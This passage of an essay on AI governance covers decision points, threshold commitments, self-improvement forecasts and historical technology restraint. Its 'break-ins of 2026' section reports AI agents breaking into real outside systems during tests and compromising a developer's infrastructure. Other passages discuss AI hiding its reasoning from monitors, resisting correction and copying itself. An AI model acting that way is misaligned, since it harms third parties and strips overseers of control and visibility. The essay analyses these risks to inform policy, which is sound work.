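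People in a crisis also argue over what kind of crisis it is. According to work by the political economist Mark Blyth, described in Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, powerful groups in the slumps of the 1930s and 1970s won support for new institutions by first persuading others what kind of crisis they faced. When Amodei says that self-improving AI needs a speed limit and Bessent says that the danger is China, they are partly competing to define what has to be decided. Whoever persuades others may help create the decision point they describe.

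### Too early to know, too late to act

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have justified redesigning cities to prevent traffic jams and smog that did not exist yet.

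This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers can ease it by learning about the harm sooner, and governments can ease it by staying able to act for longer. Collingridge preferred to keep decisions easy to correct, because he doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough. For AI, that might mean registering large clusters of chips and placing evaluators inside companies before anyone agrees on when to intervene. If a government waits for proof of danger before it starts building an inspectorate, the inspectorate won't be ready until a few years after the proof arrives.

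His remedy works best for technologies that become expensive but still possible to control. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, people could no longer correct it, so they would need evidence of the danger before that happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such evidence would persuade enough people. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look at each other to judge whether there is an emergency, so when they are all trying to look calm, they conclude that there isn't one.

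Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. People may already suspect a fire, but once the alarm sounds, they know that everyone else knows too, so nobody looks foolish for standing up. He thought there would be many signs that AGI was coming but no equivalent of the alarm, because experts could always explain away any particular advance. At a conference, he asked a panel who thought AGI was far away to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and there was a silence before anyone answered.

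The events of September 2026 fit this argument only in part. Coxon's resignation made it more acceptable to express fear, and his colleagues and several politicians did so within days. But others still thought the companies were exaggerating, and Congress has yet to pass a law. Yudkowsky also sets a high standard by looking for a sign that would settle the matter for everyone. Vannevar Bush needed to persuade only Roosevelt and a few officials in 1942, and although a treaty would need many more people to agree, it would still need far from everyone.

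Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 2026) that some of the most basic disagreements about AI safety will still be unresolved when it is too late to change course. He is more concerned with the arguments themselves than with people's reluctance to look foolish. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise. He thinks people have to act without resolving these disagreements, and he wants a pause now.

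Irving may well be right that the disagreements will last, since Yudkowsky and his critics have argued for years about whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. But that alone doesn't determine what to do, because someone who puts the danger at 1% and fears a Chinese lead can also act under uncertainty by continuing.

In the essay, Irving names four kinds of skill he thinks a superintelligence would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Researchers can test for each of these before a disaster, so they could serve as warning signs. But they are very close to skills that companies train for on purpose. For example, an improvement in planning that alarms a safety researcher may also make the model look like a better product.

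### Promises to stop at a threshold

*Threshold commitments* are the AI industry's main attempt to recognise a decision point in advance. A developer decides beforehand which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, or stop until they are ready. The company therefore makes the hard decision while the danger is still hypothetical and no finished product is waiting for release.

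Anthropic published the first prominent version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of safety levels modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In December OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

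These promises had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, though it couldn't show that the model had crossed it either. The threshold was much less precise in practice than it looked on paper, so the company had to choose how to treat an uncertain case.

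Even a good test can give mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 50 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A company that has paused twice for nothing will find a third pause hard to defend to its investors. Pausing may still be right, since a few lost months do far less harm than a catastrophe, but the company bears the losses from a delay that benefits everyone else.

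Competition can also lead developers to weaken their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, which had been in place for 29 months. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. The company also argued that testing methods had left too many results ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements.

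Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises regular public reports on risk, and a delay if, in its own judgment, it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Chris Painter of METR thought the change was understandable, but saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

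Kaplan's reason is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do has value only if the company keeps it when rivals continue, and Anthropic did not. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia discusses, observe that people don't invest in rules they expect to be overturned, which makes those rules even easier to overturn. If AI companies now expect each other's commitments to be temporary, they have little reason to plan around them.

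This is more a failure of voluntary promises than of thresholds. A law that stopped every company at the same point would remove the fear of losing ground to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones, and it would still need a test that works.

### Five questions to ask beforehand

Someone who suspects that a decision point is near can ask:

1. **Would the effects last?** If people could easily undo a bad result, they could learn by trying.
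2. **Is the window short?** If it stays open for decades, they can adjust their decision as they go.
3. **Is anyone able to choose?** Some person or group must have the power to stop, and must know that it has it.
4. **Is there a marker that people can see beforehand?** Without one, those who agree to stop in time may never agree that the time has come.
5. **Would acting early still help?** An early decision is wasted if it only moves the problem elsewhere, or if people don't know enough to use the time.

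The table applies these questions to three past cases and to the choice Kaplan describes. The answers for the past cases rely as far as possible on what people could have known at the time. In the 1974 case, a group of biologists asked for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments.

| | 1939: publish research on chain reactions? | 1945: bomb Japanese cities without warning? | 1974: pause some gene-splicing experiments? | Late 2026: let AI train its successors without human control? |
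|--|--|--|--|--|
| Lasting effects | Possibly. Szilard feared a bomb, and Fermi thought one unlikely | Yes. The Franck Report predicted an arms race | Unknown. An altered microbe might have spread | Disputed, but yes if people lost control |
| Short window | Yes, a few months | Yes, three weeks from the first test to Hiroshima | Yes. Few laboratories could do the work yet | Perhaps. Kaplan expects it between 2027 and 2030 |
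| Someone able to choose | No. Any team could publish alone | Yes, Truman, but nobody presented it to him as a choice | Yes, a small group of scientists and the agencies that funded them | Partly. Each company or government can restrain itself, but none can restrain all the others |
| Visible marker | Yes, the number of neutrons each fission released | Yes, the Trinity test | Yes. The scientists named the types of experiment | None that the main actors accept |
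| Early action would help | A little. Others would soon have found the same result | Yes for the cities, only partly for the arms race | Yes. Most of the work still lay ahead | Probably for laws and inspections. Disputed for alignment research |

The answers were most favourable for the biologists of 1974, who did pause. The answers for the summer of 1945 were also favourable on almost every question, yet the bombing went ahead. Three well-known cases are far too few to show that the questions work in general, and anyone filling in the table today knows how those cases ended, which could bias their answers.

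The missing marker is the easiest of the weak answers for late 2026 to improve. The atomic bomb had a natural marker, but legislators often have to invent one. Countries use the eighteenth birthday as the voting age because everyone can tell when it arrives, even though nobody becomes a competent voter that day. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and Amodei's waiting period after each new model are markers of this kind. Both are imperfect, but an inspector could check whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ operations without first settling whether the model was dangerous.

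## Whether AI is close to a point after which the choice is lost

A limit on training runs or a waiting period helps only if governments adopt it while they can still enforce it. They could lose that ability in at least four ways, some taking years and others only hours.

### Four ways to lose the choice

AI could improve itself faster than people can follow. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, whose text Clark reprints, warned that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Congress could still pass a law, but by then companies might have replaced the systems it covers. The build-up would probably be gradual until a quick last stretch of perhaps a few months. People may also lose track of the research well before AI does all of it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee describes days when "everything breaks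 and I don't understand why".

AI systems could also resist correction. People would know what they wanted to change, but the system would stop them, for example by hiding what it was doing or running copies of itself elsewhere. People could lose the ability to correct it within hours, though the flaw behind this might grow slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that, if AI systems build their own successors, faults that are rare at first could become more common with each generation. If a model misbehaved in 1% of cases and that rate rose by half with each generation, it would reach about a quarter of cases after eight generations.

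Society could also lose the choice if the technology spreads. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run it, and nobody can recall the copies after a theft or a public release. The weights could spread in an afternoon. Knowledge of how to train models spreads more slowly, as researchers publish papers and change jobs. A halt would still be possible after a leak, but governments would have to monitor what every owner of a large cluster was running, instead of dealing with only a few companies.

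Finally, economies or armies could come to depend on AI. A government would still be physically able to switch the systems off, just as it is able to abolish its electricity grid. This dependence would be the slowest of the four to develop and the hardest to notice. As a small example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them, because people ask AI agents instead. OpenAI could easily bring back office hours, but an army that had let AI take over its air defences would struggle to bring back the officers who used to run them, especially if its rival kept its own systems on. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, most of the economy is still decades from this kind of dependence.

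### When self-improvement would speed up

AI that does AI research would cause an intelligence explosion only if other conditions also hold. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out those conditions in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought.

If AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same, doubling the software's efficiency would let those chips run twice as many AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this added difficulty. In Eth and Davidson's model, this happens if each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles the software's efficiency.

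Suppose doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. Doubling its efficiency then takes only 1.41 times the total effort, because 1.41 × 1.41 is 2. Each doubling requires 1.41 times as much new work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing the work, so it takes only 71% as long.

Now suppose that doubling the total effort makes the software only 1.41 times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes four times as much work as the one before, with only twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year in every case, the later ones go like this:

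| Doubling total research effort multiplies efficiency by | Months for the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th doubling | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
|--|--|--|
| 4 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.41 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If the top row continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. That is impossible, so the acceleration must eventually end. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore also accounts for how far software is from its effective limits, and for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson think the accelerating case is plausible. But both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second is not independent evidence about which row is right.

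Limited computing power could stop the acceleration much earlier. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose researchers and chips for experiments matter equally, so that doubling the researchers without adding chips for experiments makes research only 1.41 times as fast. In the top row, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but research is also 1.41 times as fast, so every doubling takes twelve months and progress is steady.

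Companies can buy more chips, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit research more as other obstacles shrink. A position paper by 14 Google DeepMind researchers lists energy, hardware and high-quality training data among the obstacles to superintelligence, according to a summary on the website Mentat.

The model also assumes that people have left the research entirely. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the other 95% instantly, research would go at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but research would not keep accelerating unless people handed over the remaining 5% too.

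### How much of the research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic's own models rated who had led it, so the 26% figure depends heavily on what a Claude model classifies as leading. The rise since February is more informative than the level if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

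An experiment from April gives an idea of what AI-led research looks like. Anthropic asked Claude agents to investigate whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined agent time, with computing that cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

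Choosing what to work on is harder for AI, and also harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It was better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% for its best model of April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but the test does not show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had done badly.

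OpenAI measured how long its research organisation's AI agents ran. It divided their total running time into eight-hour days and got 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the August figure as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI did not measure output. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the total includes agents started by other agents and agents that ran at the same time. An agent that spent all night failing to fix a bug would raise the figure as much as one that made a discovery in the same time.

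OpenAI's other data suggest that people still direct much of the work. Over the previous six months, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power.

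Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. The evidence, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), was that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that an internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

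Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is a looser meaning than AI working alone, so he may not have been contradicting the finding that people were still involved. His claim that it was a major factor is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration. Things may have changed in the weeks between, or AI may have sped up the release schedule without much changing the underlying trend. He was also promoting the company's progress, whereas people writing a safety report have some reason to play down an alarming finding.

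Self-reported figures like these can show how work inside one company is changing, if the company keeps measuring it the same way. They can't be used to rank companies, because each company chose its own unit and outsiders can't check the underlying data. The figures also tend to be smaller the more directly they measure progress. Anthropic's typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

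The most useful estimate comes from METR, the outside evaluator. It put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits with what Anthropic said in August. But METR would not be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

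None of these measurements shows which row of the table describes the world. To find out, researchers would have to see whether software improvements kept coming faster while the number of chips stayed the same. But companies have been adding chips quickly the whole time, so nobody can easily tell how much of the acceleration would have happened without the added chips.

### What forecasters expect

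The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed AI forecasts and has changed them often. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in *AI 2027* in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

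Measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They later revised that figure to about 75%. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company with this system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later, he had moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

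The forecasters have also changed their method. They used to extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI could complete, which Anthropic says has been doubling about every four months. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a task AI must manage before it can replace engineers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes engineers. For example, if AI makes engineers 50% faster and that gain doubles every six months, they will be 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast as without AI over the next two years. The August forecasts predicted only slightly earlier dates than the previous ones.

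The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

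Their main reason was METR's estimate, which put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. The group deserves credit for publishing its misses and moving its dates in both directions. But its forecast moved by at least a year in three months and could easily move again, and it depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI would be making Anthropic's progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

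Sentinel, a forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). In May, before METR's estimate, Jack Clark of Anthropic had already put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He explained in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that people would be able to tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so completely autonomously. Axios pointed out that such announcements also help Anthropic's image as the responsible company.

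Investors are acting on similar expectations. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. This funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is far from proof that they are right.

The forecasts now cluster around 2027 and 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters have only a few companies to study, so they probably rely on much of the same data and will make the same mistake if that data is misleading. They are also forecasting different things, and none of them is forecasting when the choice will be lost. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher and still decide how much to let it do. Once a company has one, though, delaying the decision by a few months could matter far more than it does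 now.

### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence on whether AI systems stay within the limits people set comes from a series of accidents. In the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked as a group. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. When OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, it shut down a training service on 20 July, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

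Other companies soon reported incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s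 AI* (September 2026).

In early September it emerged that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose this, so there may be more incidents the public has not heard about.

These cases show that capable models sometimes cross a boundary to complete a task, and that several leading companies have failed to contain them. They also show that people can be wrong about where the boundary is. A model told to hack a simulated target needs to detect that it is on the real internet and stop, and these models did not.

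The incidents are fairly strong evidence that alignment and containment are inadequate, but weak evidence that people were about to lose control in the summer of 2026. The agents were in cybersecurity tests, so breaking into systems was close to what people had asked them to do. They seem to have been trying too hard to succeed at those tests, rather than pursuing long-term power or planning to survive a shutdown. People found out what had happened, and OpenAI could still shut down its training service and change the rules.

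They are also less reassuring than the small amount of damage suggests. Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm applies even if the agents have no wish to rebel, because an agent that treats overcoming every obstacle as part of its task may eventually treat the people trying to stop it as obstacles too.

OpenAI could respond in July because it knew something had gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also reported that other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

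## Whether technologies that could be built have been held back

Even if governments still have time to limit AI, they may never do so if people always build what they can. Amodei called powerful AI inevitable in January 2026, and many people believe the same about technology in general. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that this belief affects events even if it is wrong, because influential people hold it. A government that thinks a rival will certainly build a weapon has a good reason to build it first, so believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about.

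Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers two responses to the prospect of a machine that might seize control of the world. People could build a safer machine sooner, or try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. She thinks the second idea obviously deserves consideration, and points out that societies already leave many valuable things undeveloped. Her examples include human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

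The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for such cases more systematically. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He finds many promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although others at the time thought them inevitable. In an online comment about the project, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases but warned that many needed much more analysis.

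### Forgotten technologies

Abandoned technologies are easy to forget, which makes technology look more inevitable than it is. Suppose people could have built 100 dangerous technologies and built 70 of them. If everyone remembers those 70 but only three of the 30 that people declined to build, people will seem to have built 96% of the dangerous technologies they could.

A list of forgotten cases can overstate how often societies have held technologies back. A case counts as restraint only if somebody wanted the technology, could probably have had it, and held back for some other reason. Electric cars may not meet this test, since they lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century possibly because their batteries were heavy and weak. Maas's 160 candidates also can't be used to calculate a rate of restraint, because nobody knows how many technologies people could have built.

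Nuclear weapons allow a somewhat fairer count, because historians can start with the countries that considered building them. Roughly thirty have considered it since the 1940s. Ten built them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. Most of the thirty never got the bomb, though some tried and failed rather than held back. But the claim that "what can be built will be built" is true if even one country builds the technology, so the number that held back matters less if a single exception is enough to cause a disaster.

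### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

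About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them from 1979 as the work proved safer than many had feared.

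The scientists gave up some experiments for about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, so cheating would have been hard to hide, and a secret result would have earned its discoverer no credit. The temptation to cheat grew once companies saw money in the field. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

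By Maas's definition this was a delay, not restraint, since nobody meant to give up gene splicing. It is good evidence that scientists can stop quickly when respected colleagues ask them to, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up something valuable permanently.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants can inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

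Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited embryos anyway, to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child followed in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none raised a public alarm. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it.

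Families have lost little so far from the restraint on editing embryos, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Embryo editing is hard to detect, since it needs only a fertility clinic and a few skilled people. The world learned about He Jiankui's experiment quickly because he wanted to be famous for it, but a doctor serving rich clients in secret might never be discovered.

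No one besides He Jiankui had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby by the end of 2025, so the restraint mostly held despite his breach. But the incentive to break it is growing. In 2025 the American startups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive set out to develop embryo editing, and three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

### The ban on biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined. The US gave up fairly little, because Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons.

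The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

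Western governments were suspicious but could prove little until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had therefore cheated for about twenty years, and had kept going after an accident killed dozens of people in a large city. Cheating was easy to hide because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons. Soviet leaders also had a strong motive to cheat, because many of them apparently did not believe the Americans had stopped.

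The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging of the four cases for anyone who hopes for a treaty on AI. Most members seem to have complied, and no government now openly defends having biological weapons, so it was not a complete failure. But in 2001 the US rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching determined cheats.

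### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

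In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, and released a 299-page technical report. Nobody could build such bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped. The group asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror bacteria, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly and they might make good drugs.

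In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The main disagreement was about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for producing drugs but would also be a step toward making a mirror bacterium. At the end of 2025 the effort still relied mainly on scientists and their funders rather than on laws.

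Researchers have given up almost nothing that was close to being sold. They have little incentive to cheat, because even an army could not protect its own country from the bacteria. Few laboratories have the necessary skills, so other researchers would probably notice an attempt today, though that could change as the tools become cheaper. The restraint has lasted only two years, which is too short to show much, but the scientists acted while stopping was still easy.

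### How AI compares

| | What people give up | How easy it is to detect | Incentive to cheat | Whether restraint lasted |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Some experiments, for seven months | Fairly easy | Moderate | Yes, until rules replaced it |
| Heritable genome editing | Little so far | Hard | Moderate and growing | Mostly, with one known breach |
| Biological weapons | Little, for countries with nuclear weapons | Very hard | Strong for a country that distrusted its rivals | The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
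| Mirror life | Almost nothing yet | Fairly easy for now | Weak | So far |
| More capable AI | Potentially a great deal | Easy for the largest projects, hard for small ones | Very strong | Not yet tried |

People do not always build the technologies they can. Most of this restraint required little sacrifice, though, and a halt to AI would require much more. The strep A vaccine is a partial exception, because many people may have died for lack of it. But those people did not know that a rule had delayed a vaccine, and no large company was waiting to sell one. AI already has more than a billion users and the support of some of the world's richest companies.

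Violations of a restriction on AI would be easier to detect than violations of the ban on biological weapons, at least for now, because training a leading model takes a huge building full of rare chips. A bigger problem is how few violations the world could tolerate. When He Jiankui broke the rule against creating gene-edited babies, he affected three children and their families, and the rule survived. If one secret project built a superintelligence that nobody could control, there might be no chance to strengthen the restriction afterwards.

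How AI compares on the incentive to cheat depends on what governments believe. Governments that think they could control a superintelligence will see it as a very good weapon and worry about secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did. If they think they would lose control of it, building one will seem more like making a mirror bacterium, which would harm its maker along with everyone else. Evidence about alignment could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

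### Checking an agreement on AI

Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed treat AI chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count chips, but they have much more trouble determining what a chip is computing, and they cannot easily detect a better training method.

Inspectors would start by counting chips at the few factories that make advanced ones, and would then have to track where the chips go. A chip can help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away by cable. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing. Nvidia developed location software for its chips in 2025, but it is optional, so it is of little use against an owner who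 wants to hide them.

Smuggling gives an idea of how many AI chips could escape export controls. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite US efforts to enforce its export controls. Their central estimate of 140,000 is more chips than it took to train a leading model in 2025. But a treaty that China supported would be easier to enforce, because Chinese officials would help look for the chips.

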